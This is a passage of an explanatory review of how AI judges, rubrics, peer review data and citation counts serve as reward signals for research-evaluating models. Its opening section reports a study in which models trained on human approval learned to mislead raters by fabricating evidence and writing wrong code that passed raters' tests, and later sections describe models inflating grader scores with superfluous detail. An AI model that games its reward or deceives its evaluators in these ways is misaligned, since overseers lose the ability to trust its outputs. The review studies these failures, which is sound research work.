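Training raised the raters' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' accuracy barely changed. On the story questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read and avoided the obvious errors that raters look for first, and some passed every test the raters wrote. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote more varied tests, so they were not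 putting in less effort.

One measure of approval's value as a training signal is *J*, the share of correct answers that raters accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept. With the general reward, about half of the model's answers were right both before and after training, so *J* equals 1 minus twice the raters' error rate. It fell from about 0.18 to 0.04, meaning approval was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more than half the time after training.

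*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* seemed to show that ordinary training on human feedback teaches models to mislead, but its setup had serious faults. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in the code that the reward models were never given the story, so they could score only how plausible an argument sounded. The code also cut the stories so short that the model being trained lacked the information to answer 86 to 88% of the questions. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time and gave a fabricated justification.

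They then supplied the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they put back the missing-information faults but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original finding therefore depended on other details of the setup as well as the missing stories.

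Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the part with human raters. They found smaller faults in the programming setup, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but did not retrain that model. Their rerun is weak evidence about current models because Llama 3.1 dates from 2024. They report that the original researchers defend the limited information as realistic, since human raters often can't check a long source either.

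That defence is somewhat persuasive for research ideas, because a reviewer reading a proposal lacks the experimental results, much as the reward model lacked the story, and has to judge how plausible the case sounds. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but their rerun suggests that the incentive matters much less when the judge can see the evidence and the model can earn its reward by being right.

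### A checklist instead of a general rating

A rubric is a list of requirements that a grader checks one by one. For the proposed study of the drug in older mice, a rubric might require an untreated group, random assignment, timing by someone who doesn't know which mice got the drug, and a measure of disease besides time on the rod. A grader can check each of these without judging whether the study is a good idea overall.

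Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used lists of requirements to train a model to write research plans. Experts would take too long to write thousands of these lists, so the researchers had language models extract them from published papers. For each paper, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick wrote up to three research goals, each describing the problem the paper addressed without revealing its solution. It also wrote 15 requirements per goal and a reference solution based on the paper. The researchers instructed it to list what any valid plan must have and to leave out results that nobody could have predicted. Claude 4 Sonnet then kept the ten best requirements and the paper's best goal. The machine-learning training set contains 6,872 goals, each from a different paper.

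The plan writer, Qwen3-30B, sees only the goal. An unchanged copy of the same model grades the plan with the rubric and reference solution in front of it. It finds the part of the plan that deals with each requirement and lists which of seven general guidelines that part breaks, for example by being vague, poorly justified or wastefully expensive. The guidelines draw on faults that Si and colleagues had documented in AI ideas. A requirement counts as satisfied only if the grader lists no violations, and the reward is

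$$R = \frac{\text{requirements satisfied}}{\text{requirements}} - \text{penalty}$$

where the penalty is 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or ignores the required layout, and 0 otherwise. A plan that satisfies seven of ten requirements earns 0.7, or −0.3 if it is too long. The model writes eight plans per goal, and GRPO makes the better ones more likely. A model can usefully grade its own copy because checking for a random assignment that the rubric mentions is easier than thinking of it unprompted.

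Twenty-five machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing research plans a model wrote before and after training, with three experts for each of 100 goals. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons. When all three experts agreed, they preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the untrained model's for 2. The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10 after training. The experts found the trained model's plans better at meeting the stated requirements in 77% of comparisons and more thorough in ruling out other explanations in 73%. But training had also made the plans more complicated, and the experts preferred them for clarity in only 44% of comparisons and for feasibility in 36%.

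For medicine and for recent preprints in other fields, a jury of three stronger language models, rather than human experts, applied the rubrics. Goel and colleagues report a relative gain of 12 to 22% in their abstract and 10 to 15% in their results section. If the original model satisfied half of the requirements, a 12% relative gain would bring it to 56%. The model trained on medical papers also improved by 15% on machine-learning goals, so it must have learned some general planning skills.

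The jury is a much weaker source of evidence than the experts. When both compared the same machine-learning plans, the jury's majority verdict matched the experts' with a Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If both had chosen each model's plan equally often, they would have agreed on about 65% of pairs. Such a jury can detect an average improvement over many plans, but its verdict on a single plan is unreliable.

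### What the checklist fixes and what it inherits

The checklist addresses one fault in the Stanford ratings, where the overall score depended mostly on excitement and hardly at all on feasibility. If random assignment is one of ten requirements, a plan without it loses a tenth of its score, however exciting it is. Graders also use the same list for every plan with the same goal, so they can't look for strong controls in one and originality in the next. The experts judged 84% of the requirements necessary for a good plan.

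Both parts of the grading improved results in tests on a smaller model, with Claude as the scorer. Training with the goal-specific requirements and the general guidelines raised the share of requirements the model satisfied from 12.0% to 29.7%. The share reached only 20.9% without the specific requirements and 19.8% without the guidelines. Training the model to imitate the reference solutions lowered the share to 3.4%, because the model copied their style and began to ignore explicit instructions.

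When all criteria have equal weight, a fatal flaw can lower the score no more than a minor omission does. A study with no untreated mice could still earn 0.9. A rubric drawn from one paper can also favour that paper's way of solving the problem. For example, one goal is to build a system that improves the instructions language models read when they use software tools. Its rubric requires the system to decide when to stop by comparing successive versions of the instructions. That was presumably the paper's method, but a plan with another sensible stopping rule would lose the point.

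The score also rewards detail. The reference solutions, which summarise what published researchers did, satisfied only 24.1% of the requirements, less than the trained small model's plans. Goel and colleagues say this is because the summaries were vague and left out important details. A sound study would presumably also score low if it were described tersely, and a weak one could score higher by adding detail.

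The trained model learned to add detail. In early experiments its plans grew much longer, so the researchers imposed the word limit. Later, the grader's scores kept rising, but after about 120 training steps Claude's scores for the same plans stopped keeping pace. The plans now included superfluous details that may have inflated the grader's scores. The grader also rated the plans as increasingly economical, while Claude rated them as less so, and the human experts' low marks for feasibility suggest that Claude was right. The researchers used the version from step 100, which limited the damage. They could choose it because they had a stronger model to check the grader against. A developer training the strongest model available would need human experts for that check.

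Splitting a rating into items does not remove a weakness that affects how the grader judges every item. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models reviewing papers focused too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with experts. A model with that tendency would probably write technical requirements into its rubrics and grade them attentively, so a dull but valid plan could score very well. Goel and colleagues partly avoid this problem by having people choose the goal, and so judge novelty and value.

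Goel and colleagues did not carry out any of the plans, so their results do not show whether the plans would work. In 73% of comparisons, the experts thought the trained model's plan would lead to better results, but that is the same kind of forecast as the Stanford reviewers' expected effectiveness, which barely predicted the later scores. Training with the rubrics can still teach a model to write plans that experts like better, and probably ones with fewer omissions.

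### Where experts can be relied on

Experts are fairly good at telling whether they can follow a proposal. Si and colleagues recruited 66 people to carry out research ideas. Of the 23 who did not finish, only one quit because the idea was too vague, and the other 22 had personal reasons. The finished projects needed about three changes each, all to experimental details. This evidence is indirect because the first reviewers did not score clarity separately, though they gave feasibility the highest average score of any measure.

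Experts can also recognise a method that already exists and prove it by citing earlier work. Si and colleagues found that reviewers linked to earlier papers as evidence against an idea's novelty in 80 of the 298 first-stage reviews. Anyone can check this evidence by comparing the idea with the linked paper. The numerical novelty scores are less trustworthy, because their correlation with the later scores was about zero for both AI and human ideas. A reward model might therefore learn more from the links than from the scores.

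Experts are also good at catching visible mistakes when they have the relevant material and look at it. Reviewers of the finished projects criticised unsuitable measures and weak comparisons that earlier reviewers had missed. Wen and colleagues' raters easily spotted code that would read past the end of a list, but the trained model made fewer of these errors, and the raters' error rate rose.

Forecasts of whether a method will work deserve much less trust, at least when reviewers have only the proposal. So do excitement scores, the closest these studies come to a rating of importance. One AI idea was to have native speakers and cultural experts judge a model's answers, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a judge model instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human evaluation. Six of the AI ideas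 lost a human evaluation in this way, but excluding them did not shrink the gap between AI and human ideas. Even the second excitement score came from reviewers reading a four-page paper within months of the experiment, so it can't show whether the work later mattered to the field.

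## Peer review as training data and as a benchmark

Peer reviewers judge finished papers, including their results, so their opinions should be better evidence than ratings of ideas nobody has tried. Their opinions are also plentiful. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews and decisions. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) analysed 134,912 of these reviews, covering 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025. A developer can train a judge model to reproduce such verdicts, or test one against them. Both uses depend on how much a verdict reflects the paper rather than who happened to review it.

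### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, has measured the consistency of its peer review directly. In 2014 its program chairs chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the results for the 166 papers that completed the process. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, without telling the committees, and reported it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

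| Outcome | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of acceptances that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

About half of the accepted papers would therefore have been different if the conference had run its review process again. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the 2021 rate, would have disagreed on 35.1% of submissions, so the real committees were closer to chance than to full agreement. They agreed even less on which papers deserved talks or other special attention. One committee chose 29 papers and the other 25, with only three in common.

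Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the senior reviewers the other committee's reviews. In 48% of their answers, the senior reviewers said the paper could have gone either way, in 45% they stood by the original decision, and in 7% they conceded that the other committee was right. But in some cases one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The experiment may also have slightly exaggerated the disagreement, because some authors replied at length only to the committee that had given them higher scores.

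### The ceiling on predicting acceptance

This disagreement limits how well any model can predict acceptance. Let $p$ be the chance that a randomly drawn committee would accept a particular paper. Two such committees disagree about it with probability $2p(1-p)$. A model given the exact value of $p$ that always predicted the more likely verdict would be right with probability $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is larger.

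In 2021, two committees disagreed on 23% of papers. If every paper had about a 13% chance of getting its less likely verdict, the committees would disagree at that rate, and a perfect model would predict 87% of verdicts correctly. Any other pattern of chances that produces 23% disagreement lowers that maximum. If 54% of papers were certain to be rejected and the other 46% had an even chance of acceptance, no model could do better than 77%. A program that rejected every paper would also have scored 77% in 2021, so a perfect model can beat it by at most about ten percentage points on this measure.

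The real ceiling is probably even lower, because the count of agreements includes 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers, which puts the ceiling at 84%. If a model predicted such decisions with 95% accuracy, leakage would be the most likely explanation.

Random disagreement does less harm to training, where it averages out, than to testing. A model can therefore learn more about papers than its agreement with single verdicts suggests. The two committees' average scores in 2021 correlated at 0.586, so a model that perfectly predicted a typical committee's scores would correlate with either committee's scores at only about 0.77, the square root of 0.586.

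ICLR has never run such an experiment, so Huang estimated the disagreement from the spread of reviewers' scores and got 20 to 25%, depending on the year. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because when Huang checked the method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, it gave 21.9%, while the experiment had found 26.6%.

### Errors that both committees share

Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into the paper's quality, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. Quality and personal opinion contributed almost equally to the variation (1.28 and 1.27), and harshness much less (0.24). But "quality" here means only what reviewers have in common, including any shared prejudice. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both chose papers by counting references would agree perfectly and still be wrong. The consistency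 experiments therefore measure random error and can't detect the systematic error that a model learns.

Finding systematic error requires some outside measure of the papers. Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations seven years later and found no significant correlation with review scores among the 414 accepted papers (0.05). Among 680 rejected papers that they traced to other outlets, higher scores did go with more citations. They concluded that the 2014 reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and poor at identifying good ones. Part of the difference could be that accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which leaves less variation to correlate with anything. (A system called ReviewGuard goes further and trains on citations in place of reviewers' scores.)

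Acceptance doesn't guarantee that a paper is correct, either. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a language model to count objective errors, such as wrong formulas or calculations, in published AI papers. According to Qazinform, the average rose from 3.8 per NeurIPS paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The language model also makes mistakes, so the exact numbers are uncertain. But an AI system trained to treat accepted papers as good would still learn from many that contain errors.

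Huang cites an estimate that language models had substantially modified 10.6% of the sentences in ICLR's 2024 reviews. An AI reviewer trained on recent ICLR data is therefore trained partly on the output of other models.

### How ProReviewer learns to review

*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) trains a small language model (8 billion parameters) to review machine-learning papers. The model chooses which section, table or equation to open next, whereas most earlier systems went through a paper in a fixed sequence. As it reads, it keeps a log of the paper's claims, its own open questions and its notes. For example, if the introduction includes a claim that a method works across many domains, the model logs the claim as unverified. If it then finds that the experiments cover only one domain, it changes the claim's status to weak. Every strength and weakness in the final review must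 cite entries in the log, and the system rejects any point that doesn't.

Fang and colleagues drew their training and validation data from 4,011 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. They matched each paper's original version with the scores reviewers gave it before the authors could reply or revise. For testing, they used 1,000 papers from ICLR 2026, which appeared after the underlying language model was trained, to reduce the risk of leakage.

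ProReviewer first learned to imitate reviewing sessions by a Qwen model about 50 times its size. It then trained with GRPO, at first using only rewards that a program can calculate. It lost a point for any invalid step, such as opening a section that doesn't exist or finishing before it had read all the main sections. It earned a quarter of a point each for including a summary, a strength, a weakness and an overall score. The remaining reward was for agreement with the human reviewers:

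$$r = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|\hat{s} - \bar{s}|}{\kappa}\right)$$

Here $\hat{s}$ is the model's score, $\bar{s}$ is the reviewers' average, and $\kappa$ is the range of the scale, which is 9 for scores from 1 to 10. If the reviewers averaged 6 and the model gave 4, it would earn 1 − 2/9, or 0.78. A model can earn a high reward by giving cautious scores. If it gave every paper a 5, it would earn 0.89 whenever the reviewers averaged 4 or 6.

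None of these rules checks what the review says about the paper. In the second phase of training, Fang and colleagues therefore kept the existing rewards and added one from a judge model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The judge scored each review for technical depth and for how well it tied its criticisms to specific content in the paper. Both are reasonable criteria, but a detailed, specific criticism can still be mistaken.

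### What the training achieved

Three other language models rated the reviews from 0 to 1 on whether they were actionable, tied to the paper, technically deep and verifiable. The fifth measure was agreement with human scores. ProReviewer averaged 0.57, compared with 0.55 for TreeReview, the best competing system, which ran on the much larger Qwen model. About two-thirds of that lead came from score agreement, which the test measured with the same formula ProReviewer had trained on. Its 0.88 on that measure means it missed the reviewers' average score by about 1.1 points on a ten-point scale.

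Five experienced reviewers also compared the systems' reviews of 50 papers without knowing which system wrote each review. They preferred ProReviewer to every competitor on three of the four qualities but slightly preferred TreeReview on the fourth, verifiability.

The human scores seem to account for only part of the improvement. Fang and colleagues rebuilt an earlier system, ReviewRL, with the same small model and the same rewards, and it averaged 0.49, so the log and the free choice of what to read also contributed. Reinforcement learning raised the share of reviews in a valid format from 29.2% to 98.7%, which accounted for much of the improvement in the average. The large Qwen model, told to follow ProReviewer's procedure without any training, wrote the best reviews, with an average of 0.60, but its scores agreed less well with the human ones (0.72). Writing a useful review and predicting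 the reviewers' score are evidently somewhat separate skills.

Two people checked 120 review points and found that 84% rested on log entries that supported the point and described the paper faithfully. The others failed mainly because the model took a number from the wrong row or column of a table, or added an explanation the paper never gave. In another test, researchers inserted one logical error into each of 115 papers. ProReviewer's reviews mentioned 27% of the errors, and the best competitor's mentioned 21%. ProReviewer recorded some of the errors it missed in its log but left them out of the review. None of its rewards had depended on reporting real errors.

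Combining several rewards can even discourage criticism. In *REM-CTX*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2026) trained another 8-billion-parameter reviewer, partly on the sum of nine scores. Most of these measured how fully a review covered a topic such as methods, praise, suggestions or criticism. During training, the criticism score tended to fall when most of the others rose. Because praise counted as much as criticism, a less critical review could score higher overall, whether or not the paper deserved criticism.

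### Asking which review is better

The simplest way to test an AI reviewer is to ask whether its review is better than a person's. Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard did this with reviews from rapidPeer, their service that pays academics to review drafts before they are submitted to a journal. According to Times Higher Education, they had Anthropic's Claude Opus review 124 papers that had already received 134 human reviews. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared each pair of reviews using rapidPeer's own criteria and preferred the AI review every time. Three former journal editors compared ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review in 87% of cases.

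The human reviewers were a fairly strong comparison group, since they were paid and encouraged to do a good job. King also says he had expected to find a justification for human reviewing, and the result was bad news for his own service. But the editors' verdicts cover only ten pairs, and GPT-5.5 could share Claude's preferences.

Musgrave, a political scientist, raises the more serious objection that the judges never saw the papers. They could tell whether a review was thorough, clear and specific, but not whether its criticisms were true, so an invented flaw described in detail could raise a review's rating. The reward models in Wen and colleagues' experiment had the same handicap because they never received the stories.

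Musgrave also complains that King and Worthington cite evidence that AI systems prefer AI writing but did not test whether the judges were responding to style. Rewriting all the reviews in one style first, as Si and colleagues did with research ideas, would have helped. Finally, he objects that the criteria form a checklist, which favours a reviewer that comments on everything, while a good human reviewer may ignore small faults to concentrate on the one that matters to the editor. Musgrave found AI reviews useful himself. He had Claude Opus 5.5 review King and Worthington's paper, and the review criticised them for overstating their conclusions.

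King and Worthington worry that AI reviewers favour conventional ideas and could make papers more alike. Their comparison couldn't have detected this, because a preference for conventional work only shows up across many papers.

### Planting errors

Inserting a known error into a paper gives the test a correct answer. In a 2008 study, 607 reviewers assessed three papers on clinical trials without knowing that researchers had planted methodological errors in them, such as a faulty procedure for randomly assigning patients. The reviewers found 27% of the errors. (ProReviewer's 27% comes from a separate test with different papers and errors.) A team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California has now given the same papers to 15 language models, none specially trained to review medical papers. Geekweek reports that Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, GPT-6.1 Sol found 94%,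 and even the weakest model found more than half.

The models might have seen the 2008 papers during training, so Rust's team planted errors in 58 trials published in 2026, mostly after the models' knowledge cutoffs, and blocked internet access. Detection rates reached 99%, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for the result.

Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the comparison with people somewhat unfair because a language model keeps searching for errors. The 2008 reviewers weren't told to list every error. Someone who found a flaw serious enough to reject the paper had little reason to continue, and would have scored badly on the error count despite reaching the right verdict. The models can also apply reporting standards that were less widespread in 2008. Journals usually ask more than one reviewer. If three reviewers each had an independent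 27% chance of noticing an error, at least one would notice it 61% of the time. In practice, reviewers probably overlook some of the same errors, so a panel would do somewhat worse.

Even with these allowances, 96% is a very good detection rate, but false alarms are a larger problem. The models reported faults in 14 to 29% of the unaltered control cases. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 papers contain a serious methodological error, and that a model catches 96 of them but wrongly flags 14 to 29% of the other 900, or 126 to 261 papers. Only 27 to 43% of its warnings would then be correct. The best models may do better, and some of the false alarms may be real errors, since unaltered papers can contain errors too. The models also criticised trials in leading medical journals, most often for drawing conclusions that the results did not fully support.

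### What planted errors leave out

Experimenters can plant only errors that they already know how to describe, and the altered passage may contradict the rest of the paper. Clinical trials suit this test especially well because their strict formats make a missing or faulty step easier to notice. ProReviewer, which had to find logical errors in machine-learning papers, found far fewer, but it is also a much weaker model.

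Other errors leave no trace in the text. Neither a careful reader nor a program rerunning the analysis could spot that two mice were missing from the hypothetical mouse study. Planted errors also have no bearing on whether the result would replicate in another laboratory or whether it matters.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* describes a test called SPOT that uses real mistakes instead. It contains 91 errors from 83 published papers, each serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction, and its makers checked them with the papers' authors. The best model at the time found about 21% of them. Those models are now badly out of date, and Rust's results suggest that current ones would do much better. Even so, SPOT is a fairer test of what a reviewer has to do, because scientists made these mistakes and reviewers let them through.

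### Comparing scores with journals

QED Science, a company founded by the biologist Oded Rechavi of Tel Aviv University, rates papers for originality and validity. The Scientist reports that the company scored 57,455 biology preprints (papers posted online before peer review) without using the authors' names or institutions. To test the scores, QED Science examined almost 5,000 preprints, nearly 3,000 of which had since appeared in journals. Preprints with higher scores tended to appear in higher-ranking journals.

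That result is hard to interpret alone, because a score that matched journal rank perfectly would also reproduce the journals' mistakes. QED therefore paired high-scoring papers from low-ranking journals with low-scoring papers from high-ranking ones. Experts read both papers in each pair and were told not to look up where they had been published. They agreed with QED about which paper was better 75% of the time.

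This is a sensible way to find out whether a disagreement is the judge's mistake or the journal's. AlphaGo Zero's developers could settle such disputes by the result of the game, while QED used a second opinion from experts. But the 75% applies only to pairs chosen because the two measures conflicted, so it isn't the score's overall accuracy. The experts also worked from much the same text as QED, whereas a paper's journal depends on other things too, including where its authors chose to send it and how much they revised it.

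The evidence comes from the company's white paper about its own product. At least one of the experts had a preprint that QED ranked in the top 1%. She may have judged fairly, but an independent test would avoid this possible source of bias. Pedro Beltrao, a biologist at ETH Zürich with no connection to the company, thinks the score could be a useful proxy but probably captures only one aspect of a paper's value. He also says nobody should use it to evaluate scientists' careers.

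### Three ways to pass without judging the claim

An AI reviewer could do well on any one of these tests and badly on the others, and it could do well without finding out whether the drug in the mouse study slows the disease. A polite, well-organised review of that study that asked for clearer figures and more background might easily be rated above two blunt paragraphs from a neurologist, at least if the judges had not read the paper. A reviewer that listed every common flaw for every paper would find all the planted errors, and only testing it on unaltered papers would reveal the problem. A reviewer might match journals' decisions just by noticing that the study is about a Parkinson's-like disease and reports a striking benefit.

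Planted errors look the most promising as a training signal, because a program can cheaply insert as many as needed and the right answers are known in advance. A detection rate of 96% and a false-alarm rate of 14 to 29% would give a $J$ of 0.67 to 0.82, so a current model could already serve as a decent verifier if its mistakes were random. But a model trained on planted errors might learn to recognise traces of the editing rather than the errors themselves, just as KataGo learned the particular rings it practised on.

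Real errors would be a useful check on that, and authors could supply them by confirming errors found in their own papers. Qazinform reports that 35% of 733 surveyed researchers who had submitted papers to ICML 2026 said Google's Paper Assistant Tool had found errors in their manuscripts. SPOT's 91 examples are enough for a test but very few for training, and all of them are errors that somebody eventually noticed.

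## Citation counts as a reward

A developer can train a judge model on citation counts without paying raters, because databases already hold the counts for millions of papers. Reviewers judge a paper before anyone has tried to build on it, while citations come later, from researchers who had some reason to mention the paper in their own work.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citation counts to train two models. Scientific Judge predicts which of two papers has more citations, and Scientific Thinker learns to propose research ideas that the judge prefers. Tong and colleagues call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback and say it teaches scientific taste, the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact. They define a paper's impact as the total number of citations it can expect to receive, so a model that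 predicts citations perfectly has perfect judgement by definition. Their accuracy figures therefore measure how well the judge predicts citations, but not whether citations are a good measure of a paper's worth.

### Matching the papers

A paper from 2012 has had more time to be cited than one from 2022, and a paper in a large field has more researchers who might cite it. A model trained on raw counts could do well by recognising old papers in big fields. Tong and colleagues therefore took 2.1 million papers from the preprint site arXiv and paired those from the same subfield and about the same date. They kept a pair if the counts differed by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of the higher count. Papers with 20 and 12 citations qualify, while papers with 100 and 80 don't. This gave 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

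The judge reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, reasons in writing, and answers "A" or "B". It receives a reward of 1 for naming the more cited paper and 0 for naming the other. It answers each question eight times, and GRPO compares those answers and makes the successful ones more likely. As in RLVR, an automatic check supplies the reward, but this check uses citation counts, which are a proxy.

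The main test uses 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in the training set. The two papers in each pair differ by at least 32 citations and by at least half of the higher count. These gaps make the labels more reliable, since a small difference in citations can be due to luck. They also make the test easier than sorting typical papers.

Training raised the larger of the two main models, Qwen3-30B, from 69.7% to 82.7%, and a smaller one with 4 billion parameters from 58.1% to 77.3%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4, which had no special training for the task, scored 81.6%. Qwen3-30B's lead over GPT-5.4 is 11 pairs in 1,000, which could easily be chance, and GPT-5.4 was better on computer science (87.5% against 83.5%). Still, a fairly small model that matches a leading one takes little enough compute to use as a reward model.

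### Right in both orders

Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so Tong and colleagues asked about every pair twice, once in each order. These percentages count a pair as correct only if the model was right both times. A model that guesses independently each time scores 25%, and one that always answers "A" scores 0%. The smallest untrained model scored 5.3%, far below guessing, presumably because it mostly chose by position.

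Training can raise this score without teaching the model anything about citations. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 pairs correctly in both orders and always answers "A" for the other 60. In any single order it is right about 70% of the time, because about half of its "A" answers are correct by luck, but its score is 40%. If training only taught it to pick a paper at random in each of those 60 pairs and keep that choice in both orders, its score would rise to about 70%.

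The published figures put limits on how much of the gain could have come about this way. Before training, Qwen3-30B failed on 30.3% of pairs. Its accuracy in a single order was therefore between 69.7%, if it got all of those pairs wrong in both orders, and about 85%, if it got all of them right in one order. The upper figure is slightly higher than the trained model's 82.7%. Training could therefore have improved the model's knowledge of citations by anything from nothing to more than 20 percentage points. It probably learned something, since the untrained model must have been wrong in both orders on some pairs.

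The smallest model provides firmer evidence. Its score before training was 5.3%, so its single-order accuracy cannot have been above 53%. After training, that accuracy was at least 61.9%, so the model must have learned something about which papers attract citations. Greater consistency is useful even without such learning, because a judge whose verdict depends on which paper comes first is no use for ranking papers.

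### New papers, new fields and other measures

Tong and colleagues also tested whether the judge had learned more than patterns specific to its training set. The table gives the 30B model's scores, again counting only answers that were right in both orders.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
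| Main test, trained on computer science only | 1,000 | 69.7% | 76.4% |
| Biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| ICLR reviewers' scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The 2025 papers are the most important test, because the model can rely on memory for older ones. Asked to compare two papers from 2018, the judge chose Open3D, a software library for three-dimensional data, partly because it "remembered" that the library had more than 10,000 citations by 2025. This is leakage, since nobody could have known that in 2018. The judge did just as well on papers from 2025. On those published after its underlying model came out, its score still rose from 69.6% to 81.4%, so memory can't explain most of its success. But Tong and colleagues counted these citations in July 2026, when the newest papers were about seven months old and the oldest about a year and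 a half, so the test measures early popularity, not long-term impact.

A version trained only on computer science improved in every other field, from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics and from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics. The gain on biology preprints was only nine pairs. The hypothetical mouse study is in biology, and a judge that picks the more cited paper 71% of the time, when the gap is typically over 100 citations, would not help much with it.

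The high score on ICLR reviews is largely due to how Tong and colleagues chose the papers. They dropped the papers on which reviewers disagreed most or felt least confident, which removes much of the noise in reviewers' scores. Of the rest, they kept only the best-rated tenth and the worst-rated tenth. The typical pair differed by 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. In one pair, the judge correctly preferred a theoretical paper with an average of 10 to a paper with an average of 0, which is a kind of decision conferences don't need help with.

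Two further tests controlled for authors and topics. One paired papers that were connected to the same computer science professor and came out in the same three months. The other used a program to pair papers with similar titles and abstracts. The two main models still gained between 8.3 and 11.8 percentage points, so the judge isn't simply picking famous professors or fashionable subfields. These controls are good, but they don't rule out the influence of finer differences in fashion or co-authors from better-known laboratories.

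### What earns citations

Tong and colleagues support their use of citations with an argument from the philosopher David Hume, who held that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. They reason that researchers reuse and extend good scientific work, and that citations record this reuse. Physicists do cite the paper on N-subjettiness, a method for recognising the debris of heavy particles, because they use the method. But the argument supports the claim that good work gets cited, while a judge model has to infer that cited work is good. Researchers also cite papers because everyone else does, because they need an example of a popular approach, or because they think the paper is wrong.

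The judge correctly predicted that Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models would get more citations than a paper on extracting information from text, and listed "brand power" among its reasons. It also preferred a report on the Kimi k1.5 language model to a paper with computer-checked proofs, which it called rigorous and valuable but unlikely to attract broad attention. Tong and colleagues praise the model for following community interest "rather than overvaluing technical rigor in a niche subfield." That is fair if the goal is to forecast citations, but it would worry many scientists as a description of scientific taste.

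In one of its mistakes, the judge compared a paper that introduced a new benchmark and method with an overview of YOLOv11, the latest version of a popular program for detecting objects in images. The judge chose the first paper for its novelty, but the overview had more citations, so this answer would have earned a reward of 0 in training.

The online attention test has a similar drawback. Altmetric's score adds up mentions in news, social media, patents and policy documents, and Tong and colleagues note that it measures attention, not quality. They treat the judge's 86.3% on this test as a sign that its judgement transfers to other measures, but it could equally mean that the judge learned to predict attention.

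### Findings that fail to replicate

Replication projects offer a better test of the link between citations and merit, because they establish independently which findings hold up. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, compared citations of papers from leading psychology, economics and general-interest journals that other researchers had tried to replicate. According to Times Higher Education's *Studies that fail to replicate ‘get more citations’*, they covered 80 replication studies, and the papers that failed received on average 16 more citations a year than those that succeeded. For papers in *Nature* and *Science*, the gap was 38 to 44 citations a year, but that figure rests on only eight failures and 13 successes, so one or two famous papers could account for much of it. (The announcement from the authors' university, UC San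 Diego's *A New Replication Crisis*, turns a difference of 153 citations into "153 times", as a comparison with Big Think's *Studies likely to be wrong have 153 more citations* makes clear.)

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journals apply lower standards when a result is interesting. Interesting results also attract citations, so papers accepted under those lower standards would tend to be both less reliable and cited more often. If this explanation is right, a judge trained on citations would learn to favour the kind of surprising result that deserves extra suspicion.

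Other researchers have disputed the size of the effect. Yang and colleagues in 2020 and Schafmeister in 2021 looked only at a project that repeated 100 psychology experiments, and found no difference in citations between findings that replicated and findings that didn't. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also included replications from economics and general science journals, which may explain the different results. The choice of studies within the psychology project matters too. In a comment on *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), a blog post with the same title as Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's paper, a participant in the project complains that their successful replication and a few others are usually left out of reanalyses, mostly because the original results were not statistically significant.

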